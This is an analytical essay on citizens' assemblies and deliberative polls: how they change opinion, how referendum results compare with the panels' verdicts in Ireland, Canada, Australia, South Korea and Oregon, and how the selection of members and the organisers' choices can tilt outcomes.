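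The researchers first surveyed about 1,200 people by telephone. About 45 per cent were interested in taking part, but that fell below 30 per cent when the interviewers named a weekend. The researchers invited 160 people, and 100 came. On the Saturday they discussed the role of members of parliament and who should enter politics, and on the Sunday they discussed the choice between higher taxes and lower spending. A second group, who were interested but could not attend, received only the briefing paper on the economy, and 101 of them answered the survey again. A third group of about 400 only answered the survey twice.

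*Assessing the impact of deliberation and information on opinion change* (O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter, 2012) compares people who attended an assembly with people who only read a briefing paper and people who received nothing. Opposition to a property tax fell from 58 to 40 per cent among those who attended and did not change significantly in the other groups. Support for water charges rose from 62 to almost 85 per cent among those who attended, but did not change among those who only read the paper. The largest shift was on selling state assets. About half of each group opposed this at the start. Afterwards, 91 per cent of those who attended opposed it, compared with 49 per cent of those who only read the paper and 46 per cent of those who received nothing.

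As in Tanzania, information alone had little effect. The comparison again doesn't isolate the effect of discussion, because participants could also question two experts in person and were already more interested in politics than those who did not attend.

O'Malley and colleagues then ran a stricter check, measuring how far individuals had moved in either direction. If a briefing paper pushes some readers one way and some the other, the average can stay still even though many people have changed their minds. On seven of the eight economic questions the participants had moved further than the readers, but the difference was statistically significant on only two, the sale of state assets and the return of university fees. Those were the questions on which the two experts agreed, although the organisers had picked them, one from a left-leaning think tank and the other from the employers' federation,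 to put opposite cases. The participants had therefore heard little or nothing from the other side on the subjects where opinion moved most clearly. Although the 91 per cent against selling state assets is the most impressive result of the weekend, it is the least trustworthy as a measure of considered opinion.

Suiter, Farrell and O’Malley (2014), in *When do deliberative citizens change their opinions?*, found that people under 65 with moderate knowledge were the most likely to change their minds in the pilot, and that having a mixture of people at the table made change more likely. Perhaps people with moderate knowledge know enough to follow an argument but not so much that they have already made up their minds. In the abortion assembly, however, Farrell and colleagues found that opinion change was linked to education but not to how much members thought they knew. These findings do not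 give organisers a reliable way to predict whose opinions are still open.

### Marriage, and the age of presidents

Soon afterwards, the government set up its own body, the Convention on the Constitution, which met from 2012 to 2014 and had 66 citizens chosen by lot, 33 politicians and a chair. It recommended, among other things, a referendum on same-sex marriage, which passed in May 2015 with 62 per cent of the vote. Carnegie UK's *Citizens’ Assembly of Ireland* treats that result and the 2018 vote as leading examples of deliberation influencing public decisions.

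It also mentions that the country voted on two of the convention's recommendations that month. The other was to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates, and 73 per cent of voters rejected it. The convention had recommended both changes, so its endorsement alone can't explain why gay marriage passed. Voters had been arguing about gay marriage for years and many knew somebody whose life it would change, whereas few had ever wanted a younger president.

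### The defeats of 2024

Ireland's next attempt to follow an assembly with a constitutional vote went much worse. An assembly on gender equality met from January 2020 to April 2021, mostly online because of the pandemic. Parliament had given it a long list of subjects, which its chair called "a bit of a shopping list", and it produced 45 recommendations. Suiter, Park and colleagues (2021), in their *Evaluation Report of the Irish Citizens’ Assembly on Gender Equality*, thought the assembly was very well run and found that members had learned a good deal, although 37 of the original 99 had to be replaced. They also warned that so many recommendations would let the government pick the ones it liked.

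Two of the recommendations concerned an article of the 1937 constitution that based the family on marriage and praised women's work in the home. On 8 March 2024, almost three years after the assembly finished, the government put its own versions to a vote. The main political parties supported both amendments, but voters rejected them. According to *"No" in referendums on gender equality*, 67.7 per cent voted against the family amendment, on a turnout of 44.4 per cent. The care amendment was rejected by 73.9 per cent of voters, the highest No vote in any Irish referendum. *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family* (McMorrow, 2024) reports that it lost in all 39 constituencies.

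The government stayed fairly close to the assembly's position on the family. Members had wanted the constitution to protect families not based on marriage, and the new text would have recognised families founded on marriage or on "other durable relationships". The government departed from the assembly on care. Members had wanted to oblige the state to support care both in the home and in the wider community, but the government's text said only that the state would strive to support "the provision of care by members of a family to one another", as quoted in IrishCentral's *Family care referendums defeated*. CIVICUS's *The referendums failed because the government overlooked the need to engage*, from an international alliance of campaigning groups, criticises this narrowing. It also complains that the government published the wording in December 2023 and left itself only six weeks to explain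 it.

Some people voted No because the changes did too little. In The Irish Times' *No voters have their say* (2024), a reader named Walsh complained that the government had failed to listen to the assembly and that the wording "didn't go far enough", particularly on care. Others presumably voted No to defend the traditional family, and the vote count doesn't distinguish between the two groups. The amendments' limited practical effect may also have mattered. Verfassungsblog's *Rejecting Lip Service or Validating 1930s Family Values?* (2024) points out that in 2015 and 2018 the constitution had blocked specific reforms, so a Yes vote had an obvious effect. The 2024 amendments were more abstract, and it was harder to say what anyone would gain.

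The vote on care is poor evidence against the assembly's judgment, because the public never voted on what its members had proposed. The vote on the family is stronger evidence, because the text was roughly what members had asked for and it lost by more than two to one. A clearer phrase than "durable relationships" might have done better, but nobody has tested that.

An advocate could fairly reply that most voters in 2024 had not studied the question, but those in 2018 had not spent five weekends on abortion either. The 2018 voters had talked about their subject for much longer, and more of them turned out, so their verdict probably deserves more weight. Even so, it would be inconsistent to count the 2018 result as confirmation of the method and dismiss the 2024 result as irrelevant. In these votes and the two in 2015, voters sometimes agreed with Irish mini-publics and sometimes rejected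 their proposals by large majorities.

The defeats count against one suspicion about 2018, that voters will approve whatever an assembly and the main parties propose. They also expose a weakness in the process: others can change a proposal before the public votes on it, however well the members deliberated. In 2017 the members redrafted their own ballot, and the government kept to the substance of their choices. In 2024 ministers rewrote the proposal on care after the assembly had ended. If a mini-public approved a revocation and somebody else then drafted the text for the public vote, neither result would be good evidence about the other.

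No assembly is sitting in Ireland at present. The official Citizens' Assembly website lists six, the latest of which dealt with drug use in 2023. In June 2026, the parliament's committee on artificial intelligence recommended a new one on how the country should deal with the changes AI will bring. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the committee's vice-chair, James Geoghegan, argues that earlier assemblies helped to develop approaches to complex problems and "generated real momentum for action". On abortion, at least, the claim about momentum is easier to support. The members helped politicians act on a change of opinion that had already taken place, but this does not show that the change was considered.

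## Does the wider public reach the same verdict?

Advocates of mini-publics claim that a panel's conclusions show what people who never attended would think on reflection. A referendum is an imperfect test of this claim. It puts the same question to everybody, but most voters haven't spent even a weekend studying it. Voters may therefore reject a panel's recommendation even if the panel was right about what they would think on reflection. They may also reject it because the panel's members were never much like the public. In Ireland, voters sometimes agreed with the assemblies and sometimes did not. Referendums in Canada and Australia also allow a comparison.

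| Proposal | Panel's support before | Panel's support after | Popular vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia 2005: single transferable vote | – | 95% | 57.7% |
| British Columbia 2009: the same proposal | – | 95% (the same panel vote) | 39.1% |
| Ontario 2007: mixed member proportional system | – | large majority | 36.9% |
| Australia 1999: republic with a president chosen by parliament | 57% | 73% | 45% |

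The Canadian rows have no useful starting figure, because the members began by knowing almost nothing about electoral systems.

### Two Canadian assemblies and three referendums

In 2003 the premier of British Columbia, Gordon Campbell, announced a citizens' assembly on how the province elects its legislature and promised a referendum on any change it recommended. Under the existing system, the candidate with the most votes in each district won the seat. In 1996 this gave a majority of seats to the party that came second in votes, and in 2001 it left the main opposition party with two seats. French (2012), in *Second Thoughts on the First Citizens Assemblies*, describes how the assembly's 161 members, chosen by lot with quotas for sex, age and district, attended lectures, held 50 public hearings and then weighed the alternatives. They voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote,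 under which people rank candidates in larger districts that each elect several legislators.

To pass, the proposal needed 60 per cent of the vote and majorities in 48 of the 79 districts. Elections BC's *Chief Electoral Officer Announces Results of the Referendum on Electoral Reform* (2005) reports that it won 57.69 per cent and majorities in 77 districts. The government put the same proposal to voters again in May 2009. According to the Political Database of the Americas, it won 39.1 per cent and majorities in only seven of 85 districts.

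The assembly's recommendation had not changed, so the fall of almost 19 points in support can't reflect on its quality. Warren and Gastil (2015), in *Can Deliberative Minipublics Address the Cognitive Challenges of Democratic Citizenship?*, suggest that by 2009 people had forgotten the assembly and so could no longer rely on its endorsement. French suggests that much of the support in 2005 may have come from memories of the two lopsided elections rather than respect for the assembly.

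Neither explanation fits well with the idea that voters simply lacked information. Stephenson and Tanguay (2009), in *Ontario’s Referendum on Proportional Representation*, note that before the second vote the government promised more public information, including a map of the new districts, and money for campaigns on both sides. If ignorance of the proposal had been the main obstacle, support should have risen. Perhaps many people first heard the case against it in 2009, which would make the near-victory of 2005 the less considered result.

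Ontario's 103-member assembly recommended a mixed member proportional system. Voters would still elect local representatives, and members from party lists would bring each party's share of the seats closer to its share of the vote. Only 36.9 per cent of voters supported the change. LeDuc, Bastedo and Baquero (2008), in *The Quiet Referendum*, found that very few people knew the assembly existed.

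After the Ontario vote, Stephenson and Tanguay analysed a survey of 1,000 people. Those who felt familiar with the proposed system were more likely to support it, but the researchers doubt that a better campaign would have raised support to the required 60 per cent. Informed voters who cared about proportional results connected that concern with the referendum, but too few people shared it.

Fournier and colleagues, in a larger study of the assemblies, are more optimistic about the effect of information. They simulated a referendum in which every voter knew as much as the best-informed minority and found much more support for the assemblies' proposals. French, reviewing the study, points out that people who already disliked the electoral system had more reason to read about it. If so, informing everyone else would not necessarily make them supporters.

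The panels may also have been unlike the public. Only about 6 per cent of invited voters responded, and the members became less like the public as they learned. At the hearings in British Columbia, the overwhelming majority of speakers wanted a mixed member system, but the members preferred the single transferable vote and felt that their greater knowledge entitled them to choose it. French concludes that it is hard to keep describing such people as "people like me".

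Advocates claim only that the public would agree with the panel if it had studied as much, so the members' expertise is not in itself an objection. The claim fails if people who accept an invitation to serve respond to evidence differently from people who decline, or if a second panel from the same province would have reached a different verdict. French finds it hard to believe that any other assembly in British Columbia would also have picked the single transferable vote, and nobody convened another one to test this.

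### Breaking down the gap in Australia

In November 1999, Australians voted on whether to replace the Queen and her governor-general with a president chosen by two thirds of parliament. Two weeks earlier, 347 people met for a deliberative poll in Canberra. Luskin, Fishkin and colleagues report in *Deliberation and Referendum Voting* that participants' support for the proposal rose from 57 to 73 per cent. Voters rejected it in the referendum by 55 per cent to 45.

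The organisers interviewed 1,220 people before inviting them to the event, so the 28-point gap between the panel and the voters can be roughly divided into three parts. In the interviews, 57 per cent of those who later attended favoured the proposal, compared with 51 per cent of those who did not. This six-point difference is the part of the gap that might reflect an unusual panel, though it could be due to chance. Support among participants then rose by 16 points during the weekend. The remaining six points are the difference between the 51 per cent of non-participants who said Yes in the interview and the 45 per cent of voters who said Yes at the polls, after a campaign in which the prime minister opposed the change.

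More than half of the gap therefore appeared during the event. The share of correct answers to four questions about the proposal and the existing system rose from 37 to 78 per cent, and the share of participants who thought that a republic would have to change the flag fell from 59 to 8 per cent. Participants who knew most at the end had moved furthest towards Yes, while the initial opinions of a person's discussion group made little difference.

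But the vote didn't depend mainly on the flag. Many people who wanted a republic wanted to elect the president themselves, and they thought the proposal changed too little. In *Elite division and voter confusion*, Higley and McAllister (2002) also point to this split, which let the monarchy survive although most voters favoured a republic. The deliberative poll asked participants to choose among all three options.

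| First choice | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| President chosen by parliament (the proposal) | 21% | 64% |
| President elected by the people | 51.5% | 20.5% |
| No change | 27.5% | 15.7% |

Luskin and colleagues think many participants gave up on direct election because they came to believe it would turn the presidency into a party-political office. Over the same weekend, the share who wanted a president from outside politics rose from 53 to 88 per cent. The belief about direct election is a reasonable prediction, but experts can dispute it, unlike what the proposal said about dismissing a president. An Australian could have studied the question and still wanted to elect the president without being misinformed. So some of the 16 points came from correcting errors, and some probably from accepting one side of a contested argument.

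The researchers are more confident. They write that the voters "got the referendum quite wrong" from the perspective of the poll, and that the republic would have won if the whole electorate had learned and thought more. To show that the result didn't depend on one set of speakers, they cite eight regional polls on electricity, which produced very similar results despite different experts, briefing materials and participants. This is a good answer to French's question about a second panel for electricity, but there was only one deliberative weekend on the republic. The paper also doesn't compare the 16-point shift with changes among people who stayed at home, so it can't separate the event's effect from the campaign's.

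Denmark held a deliberative poll a few weeks before its referendum on the euro in September 2000. *How deliberation makes better citizens* (Hansen and Normann Andersen, 2007) reports considerable changes of opinion among the 364 participants, even though Danes had already voted on European questions five times since 1972. The country then rejected the euro by 53 per cent to 47. Because voters were so evenly divided, a small shift in a panel could have moved its majority to either side, so whether it matched the referendum result would have meant little.

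### A project already under way in South Korea

During South Korea's 2017 presidential campaign, Moon Jae-in promised to scrap two unfinished nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, which were almost 30 per cent complete. After he won, his government paused construction for three months, appointed a committee under a former Supreme Court judge to organise a public deliberation, and said it would respect the outcome.

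The committee's pollsters interviewed 20,006 people by telephone. From nearly 6,000 who were willing to take part, the committee drew 500, with quotas for age, sex and, unusually, opinion on the reactors. The opinion quota guarded against a shortage of members on one side, which Ireland's abortion assembly seems to have had. In September, 478 people attended an opening day. They then studied a briefing book and online lectures for about four weeks, and 471 of them completed a three-day meeting in October, where they held small-group discussions and questioned experts from both sides.

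| Opinion on the two reactors | Telephone survey | Start of the final meeting | End of the final meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish them | 36.6% | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| Abandon them | 27.6% | 30.7% | 39.4% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 24.6% | 3.3% |

When the committee asked for a straight choice, 59.5 per cent wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5 per cent wanted to abandon them. Both sides had gained support, but this could have happened without anyone switching sides if the undecided had split about 64 to 36. The totals are therefore better evidence that undecided people chose a side than that others changed theirs. The government accepted the result and construction resumed. No referendum followed, so there is no popular vote to compare with the panel's.

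On a separate question, 53 per cent of the members wanted the country to reduce its use of nuclear power, and only about 10 per cent wanted to expand it. The two answers are consistent, since someone may oppose new reactors and still want to finish two that have already cost a great deal of money. Any panel on a revocation would face a similar situation, because the override authority would already exist and society would have adapted to it. A vote to keep the authority would not show that the members would have created it, and members considering whether to end it would need to weigh the disadvantages of doing so.

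### Sending the findings to every voter

Before an election, Oregon tells voters some of what a citizen panel has learned. The legislature created the Citizens' Initiative Review in 2009. It brings together about two dozen voters, chosen nearly at random, to study one measure on the state ballot. Warren and Gastil describe a process that usually takes five days, during which the panel questions campaigners for both sides and neutral witnesses. It then writes a single page containing its main factual findings, the best arguments for and against, and the number of members on each side. The state prints this page in the pamphlet that goes to every household with a registered voter.

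In 2010 a panel considered a measure, supported by nearly 70 per cent of voters, to impose longer mandatory prison sentences. Most of the panel's members said they had arrived without a fixed position, and the panel opposed the measure by 21 votes to 3. In an online experiment, about two thirds of people who saw no information, or only the official information, favoured the measure, compared with 40 per cent of those who read the panel's page.

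This result is much clearer than any from Canada because the researchers decided who read the page. It answers French's objection that interested people inform themselves, at least for this measure. The actual electorate still passed the measure with about 57 per cent of the vote. Only 40 per cent of voters had heard of the review in 2010, so most had no chance to react to its findings. By 2014, 54 per cent had heard of it, and two thirds of those, or a little over a third of all voters, had read a statement.

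Readers in the experiment became less certain how to vote and more likely to think they needed further information, rather than simply adopting the panel's conclusion. This may be the most encouraging finding for a mini-public meant to promote considered opinion, because a page that makes people hesitate over a popular slogan is useful even if they later vote for it.

The broadest evidence concerns what readers learn. In *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) combined experiments on thirteen such panels in Oregon, Arizona, California, Colorado and Massachusetts between 2010 and 2018. The 10,872 respondents were registered voters who had not yet voted. Some, chosen at random, read the panel's statement, while the others saw nothing or the official voter guide. Everyone then judged whether factual claims about the ballot measure were true and said how sure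 they were. Each answer was scored from −2 (confidently wrong) to +2 (confidently right).

Readers of the statement did better on average in every large group the researchers examined. The gains were about equal for men and women, and across ages, education levels and degrees of interest in politics. They were slightly smaller for Asian, black and Hispanic respondents than for white ones. Reading the statement raised the share of confidently correct answers by about 10 percentage points among white respondents and 7 among Hispanic respondents. Neither lower trust in deliberation nor prior knowledge explained the difference. Ársælsson and Gastil wonder whether people from minorities doubt that a panel of 20 to 24 people, which in Oregon is mostly white, has heard their concerns. The experiments did not test this.

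The results are strong evidence that an ordinary voter can absorb a panel's findings from one page, but weaker evidence that the voter ends up with a considered opinion. The study measured knowledge rather than votes, and it did so in the same survey in which people read the statement, so it can't show how much they remembered on polling day. The claims tested came from the panels' own statements, so a higher score means that readers believed what the panel told them. That is an improvement when the panel is right, but a misled panel would pass on its errors just as effectively.

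Outside Oregon the evidence is thin. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet (2023) reviewed 60 studies of lasting effects on participants and of effects on everyone else. They found some consistent signs that mini-publics influence people who did not take part, but judged the evidence for most effects tentative. A Swiss experiment by Heimann and Veri, in *Deliberation Beyond the Room*, is designed to test whether people respond to the arguments for a panel's recommendations or trust the panel itself. It presents real recommendations from a 2025 citizens' panel and varies whether people believe they came from the panel or from parliament. If the source makes a large difference, people are trusting the panel.

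### Should people defer to a panel?

Fournier and colleagues noticed that if referendums fail because voters don't understand the question, while a citizens' assembly does, it seems odd to give voters the last word. The panel could decide instead, as one very nearly did in South Korea.

Cristina Lafont objects that letting a panel rule on the public's behalf would require citizens to obey decisions based on views they have not formed. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation*, by Fishkin's team, acknowledges that when deliberation changes participants' opinions a great deal, many people outside will disagree with the result and will not feel that it represents them. The panel therefore either gives the same answer as an ordinary poll, because its members kept their original opinions, or speaks for a public that doesn't yet agree with it, because they changed their minds.

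Fishkin's team offers three replies. The first is that the panel shows what the people outside would think under good conditions. Even if that is true, it doesn't meet the objection, because those people still haven't heard the arguments that would persuade them. The second is to publicise the panel's reasons, as Oregon does, although the researchers warn that mere exposure often has little effect on polarised questions and sometimes backfires. The third is to let everybody deliberate in small online groups with an automated moderator. This would answer Lafont's objection completely, but it would make the panel much less necessary.

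The political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren defend a more modest kind of deference. Nobody can study every public question, so people constantly rely on others, such as doctors or judges. In Warren and Gastil's version, trust is a judgement that a person can make well or badly, and it is reasonable when the trusted party is competent and shares the truster's interests. Politicians and campaigners are often competent, but they tend to use their knowledge to defend positions they already hold. Members of a mini-public learn about the subject without a career or cause that depends on the answer, so a busy voter has some reason to treat them as trusted advisers.

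Some voters in British Columbia seem to have reasoned this way in 2005. Few understood the single transferable vote. According to survey research that Warren and Gastil cite, about three fifths of voters distrusted politics and mainly wanted to know whether the assembly consisted of people like themselves. A better-educated group also asked whether it was competent. In both groups, people who knew more about the assembly were more likely to support its proposal. This finding has the same weakness as the other Canadian surveys, since supporters of reform had more reason to find out who had proposed it. Voters also can't rely on an assembly they have never heard of, and Ontario shows how easily that problem arises.

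A voter who relies on a panel also has to guess which of its members to follow. In South Korea, 40.5 per cent of the members still wanted to abandon the reactors after a month of study, so a voter who had not studied the question had no particular reason to assume they would have joined the majority. The British Columbia panel was nearly unanimous, which left much less doubt. Warren and Gastil themselves think a panel is most suitable as a guide to a decision when it reaches a consensus or a very large majority. By that standard, the Korean panel was a useful source of information but a weak substitute for the public's own judgement.

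This kind of trust suits a panel that only advises. Voters can follow its findings or ignore them because its members seem unrepresentative, and Lafont's objection has little force because nobody has to obey. The defence doesn't extend easily to a panel that decides, since its verdict also binds people who distrust it. In South Korea, an elected government took responsibility for accepting the panel's verdict, and voters could punish that government at the next election. This partly answers the objection for a pair of reactors. It would be a much weaker answer for a decision about a superintelligence's override authority, because voters might not be able to reverse that decision by changing the government.

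## How can selection and organisation tilt the result?

A voter who trusts a panel is also trusting the people who organised it. Before the members vote, somebody invites people, chooses among the volunteers, sets the question, writes the briefing papers, picks the witnesses, hires the facilitators and designs the ballot. An organiser or an interested party can push the outcome one way at any of these steps. Most of the documented cases look like accidents or well-meant shortcuts, but these can tilt a result as much as deliberate manipulation can.

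### Who accepts the invitation

Most people who receive an invitation decline it, and those who accept may hold different opinions from those who don't. Suppose an organiser invites 10,000 people at random from a public that is evenly divided on a proposal, and 10 per cent of supporters but only 5 per cent of opponents accept. The pool of volunteers will contain about 500 supporters and 250 opponents, so it will be about 67 per cent in favour before anyone has heard a witness.

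Demographic quotas may do little to change this. Suppose half the population is under 50, and 70 per cent of the younger half and 30 per cent of the older half favour the proposal.

| Age group | Supporters invited | Opponents invited | Supporters who accept | Opponents who accept | Volunteers in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 350 | 75 | 82% |
| 50 and over | 1,500 | 3,500 | 150 | 175 | 46% |
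| Everyone | 5,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 250 | 67% |

The pool has too many young people, so an organiser with an age quota would take equal numbers from each age group. The panel would then be about 64 per cent in favour instead of 67. Most of the bias would remain, because supporters of every age were keener to attend. If age had nothing to do with opinion, the quota would not reduce the bias. Something similar probably left Ireland's abortion assembly with too few opponents of change.

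Even a random sample can differ from the public by chance. If the public is evenly split, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of people sampled. That is about 10 percentage points for 99 people, the size of the Irish assembly, and about 4 for 523, the number who stayed to the end in Dallas. At least 60 of the 99, or 284 of the 523, would have to vote the same way before one could be fairly sure that most of the public would too. The Irish members' 87 per cent vote against keeping the Eighth Amendment in full is well above that threshold, but their 56 per cent vote for replacing rather than deleting it is below it. Even these thresholds are slightly too low, because the calculation treats members' votes as independent, although members talk to one another for days.

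A larger panel reduces the error from chance but not the bias. If an organiser drew 523 people from the pool in the example, about 67 per cent would be in favour, and the small margin of error would make the wrong answer look certain.

### Choosing among the volunteers

Quotas set a minimum and maximum number of members from each group. A panel of 40 might have to include between 19 and 21 women, with similar limits for age, education and region. Satisfying all the limits at once is hard. Older computer programs did it by adding members one at a time, choosing at random among those who seemed unlikely to make a quota impossible to meet later.

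Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*, found that a widely used selection program gave some volunteers almost no chance of a seat. The largest of the ten volunteer pools they examined had 1,727 people for 110 places. With equal chances, each would have had a 6.4 per cent chance of selection, but the program gave those least likely to be chosen at most 0.03 per cent.

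Their own method calculates the odds of choosing each panel before the draw. The program starts with a few panels that satisfy the quotas and finds the fairest odds for choosing among them. It then looks for another valid panel that would make the odds fairer, and repeats this until no such panel exists. It then draws one panel according to those odds. "Fairest" can be defined in several ways. Leximin, the version organisers commonly use, makes the lowest chance any volunteer has as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, it raised the lowest chance to 2.6 per cent.

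This is an improvement for people with unusual combinations of characteristics, whom the older program nearly shut out. But Leximin only allocates seats among people who have already volunteered, and 67 per cent of the volunteers in the example were in favour. In *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020) also try to correct for who volunteers. They use data from a real panel and public surveys to estimate how likely each volunteer was to take part, and their algorithm uses those estimates to bring everyone's overall chance of serving closer to equal. It can't correct for opinions that the data don't cover.

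The direct remedy is a quota on opinion, as in South Korea. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) gives an example in which 18 per cent of the public are not very concerned about climate change. Under the quota, a panel of 100 would need 16 to 20 such people, even if they made up only 5 per cent of the volunteers.

Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested whether other quotas could do the same job. They used Leximin to draw panels from a pool of 1,151 British survey respondents. Panels with demographic quotas matched the pool's level of concern about climate no better than simple random draws did, and adding quotas for party barely helped. A quota on climate concern greatly reduced the error. The experiment shows that age, education and even party can be poor substitutes for someone's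 view of the issue, but it doesn't measure self-selection, because the respondents had not volunteered for an assembly.

### Volunteers who lie

Quotas give people a reason to misdescribe themselves. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, describe a ten-person panel on climate policy, with numbers based on a real case. In the population, 80 per cent are more concerned about the climate and 20 per cent are less concerned, so the quotas give the two groups eight seats and two seats. Of 100 volunteers, 96 are more concerned and four are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for eight seats, so her chance of selection is about 8 per cent. If she says she is less concerned, she is one of five people competing for two seats, and her chance rises to 40 per cent. If she is selected that way,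 her side also gains a ninth seat.

Reserving seats by opinion is the best remedy for self-selection, but it is also the easiest to cheat, because nobody can check whether people hold the opinions they claim. Suppose the organiser in the earlier example reserves 50 of 100 seats for opponents. A supporter then has a 10 per cent chance of a seat and an opponent 20 per cent. If one supporter in ten pretends to be an opponent, about eight of the opponents' seats will go to supporters, and the panel will have about 58 supporters and 42 opponents instead of 50 of each. In a dispute over a superintelligence's override authority, people on both sides would have a strong motive to lie about their views in this way.

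The choice of algorithm affects how much a volunteer can gain by lying. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues prove that under Leximin, in the worst case, a single volunteer can go from no chance of a seat to a certain one by lying, however large the pool. Leximin allows this because it will give one person a very high chance if that helps raise the lowest chances. An algorithm that keeps the highest chance as low as possible is much harder to exploit, but it often leaves some volunteers with no chance.

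Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks. It chooses the lottery that makes this sum as small as possible:

highest chance ÷ average chance + average chance ÷ lowest chance

The Goldilocks algorithm penalises both very high and very low chances of selection. On data from nine real assemblies, it came within 10 per cent of the best possible highest and lowest chances in seven. But in four of the nine, the quotas were so tight that at least one volunteer was certain of a seat under any algorithm. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) notes that the earlier proofs concern algorithms that meet their targets on average, whereas organisers need every panel to meet its quotas.

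It is unclear how often people lie. Baharav and Flanigan have only anecdotes from organisers, who say that liars mostly claim to belong to marginalised groups, lie about characteristics that are hard to verify, and act alone. The two researchers expect that this could change if such panels became more important politically. An algorithm can limit what each liar gains but can't identify the liars.

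### Who leaves, and who replaces them

A representative panel can become unbalanced if members drop out before it meets. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, compared dropout rates across 25 assemblies in Canada and the United States. Young people, members of racial minorities, people in insecure housing and those with the least education were more likely to drop out. Organisers usually keep alternates in reserve, but often choose them by guesswork. Assos and colleagues use past records to predict who will drop out and choose alternates accordingly, which kept panels more representative in tests on real data.

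In a long assembly, whoever finds the replacements has a second chance to shape the panel. The Irish Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members* records 53 replacements for the assembly's 99 seats between 2016 and 2018. Wexford Echo (2016) reported that one member was replaced early on after being found to have campaigned for a pro-choice group four years before.

One recruiter brought in all seven irregular members who joined in the winter of 2017–18, finding them by telephone through friends and family instead of knocking on doors. They made up more than half of that winter's 13 new recruits. There is no sign that the recruiter cared how referendums are run. But because of these seven members, the chair could no longer determine the majority view on four questions, according to a statement by the Citizens' Assembly. Two of the four had passed with 52 and 51 per cent.

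### From the question to the ballot

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate shows how organisers can shape a result after they have chosen the members. President Emmanuel Macron announced it in 2019, after the "yellow vest" protests, which began partly over a planned rise in the carbon tax. Its 150 members, chosen by lot, had to propose ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from 1990 levels by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Macron promised to pass on their proposals "without filter" if they were ready to become law. About 30 researchers watched the proceedings, and *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* (Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, 2022) describes what they saw.

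A governance committee, led by two people from think tanks, set the agenda and divided the members into five groups on housing, work, transport, food and consumption. All five topics concerned the demand for energy, so the convention largely ignored its supply, including the role of nuclear power. An assembly can only give a considered answer to the question it receives, and a slightly different question may produce a different result. South Korea's panel, for example, voted to finish two nuclear reactors and, on another question, to reduce the use of nuclear power.

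The committee also invited most of the speakers. It did not consistently explain its choices or separate academic experts from campaigners, and it ignored some of the members' requests for particular witnesses. Speakers on the same subject usually took turns and could not challenge one another's evidence. This matters because 92 per cent of the 65 members who answered a survey at the last main session named outside experts among the most important sources of their opinions.

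In Ireland's 2011 pilot, opinion moved most clearly on the two questions where the experts agreed. At the Irish constitutional convention of 2012–14, too, the experts all agreed that the country should keep its electoral system, the political scientist Eoin O'Malley recalls in an article quoted in Equality by Lot's *Citizens’ assemblies are open to manipulation*. Nobody had planned this, but O'Malley thinks the members debated the system's flaws less than they should have.

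Briefing papers may have less influence than witnesses. Balanced material had little effect by itself in Tanzania and in the Irish pilot. But a slanted paper could have more effect than a balanced one, and it could also influence what members think to ask the witnesses. Researchers could test this fairly by giving half the small groups at an event a booklet that omitted one side's best argument, though an organiser could hardly justify that if a government meant to follow the event's advice.

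The French facilitators tried to avoid conflict and preferred consensus to interim votes. *Deliberating on Climate Action*, an earlier summary by the researchers, said this left little room for dissent. Elsewhere, facilitators' influence has ranged from negligible in Tanzania to very large in São Tomé and Príncipe.

At the end, the French members voted on 150 measures in 44 blocks of up to 13. They learned the voting rules only a few hours beforehand, and many objected. A member who liked five measures in a block and disliked the sixth had to accept or reject all six. Forty-three blocks passed, all but one with at least 85 per cent. Giraudet and colleagues think that voting by block helped produce these majorities. They also point to the trust that had grown among members, most of whom had helped write only about a fifth of the measures.

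### Did the organisers write the result?

Experts and organisers helped to shape the French proposals. Lawyers turned the members' ideas into legal text between sessions. The researchers saw some experts push for measures or dismiss them, and they heard one of the committee's leaders speak as an expert. A guarantor, whose job was to oversee the impartiality of the process, gave members opinions on some measures.

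Giraudet and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the members remained responsible for what they proposed. Their best evidence is that members sometimes defied the organisers. Prominent figures on the committee had encouraged them to send their proposals to referendums, but 60 to 80 per cent voted against doing so for the technical measures. The members also proposed a crime of "ecocide", which went beyond the government's request, and lower speed limits, which most experts had not suggested.

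The carbon tax is a more ambiguous example. At the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising it. At the second, a few members angrily interrupted a discussion among economists, and the convention never returned to the subject. In the final votes, 57 per cent backed a five-year moratorium on discussing an increase, and 28 per cent opposed it. The episode shows that the organisers did not control everything, but the vote is poor evidence of considered opinion because a few angry members had ended the debate.

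The members' own account mostly favours the organisers. Of the 63 who answered, only seven said the governance committee had proposed measures they had not already thought of, but 16 said this of the advisory groups and 27 of the outside experts. Fewer than half of the members answered, however, and the Finnish research on opinion change suggests that people do not reliably report how their own thinking changed.

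In a separate survey of the wider public, more than 65 per cent supported each of the measures that the convention considered putting to a referendum, so the organisers did not lead the members to proposals that most people disliked. But the members were more worried about the environment than the public was, because the organisers had set no quota on attitudes to climate. The survey can't show whether a more typical panel would have chosen the same measures.

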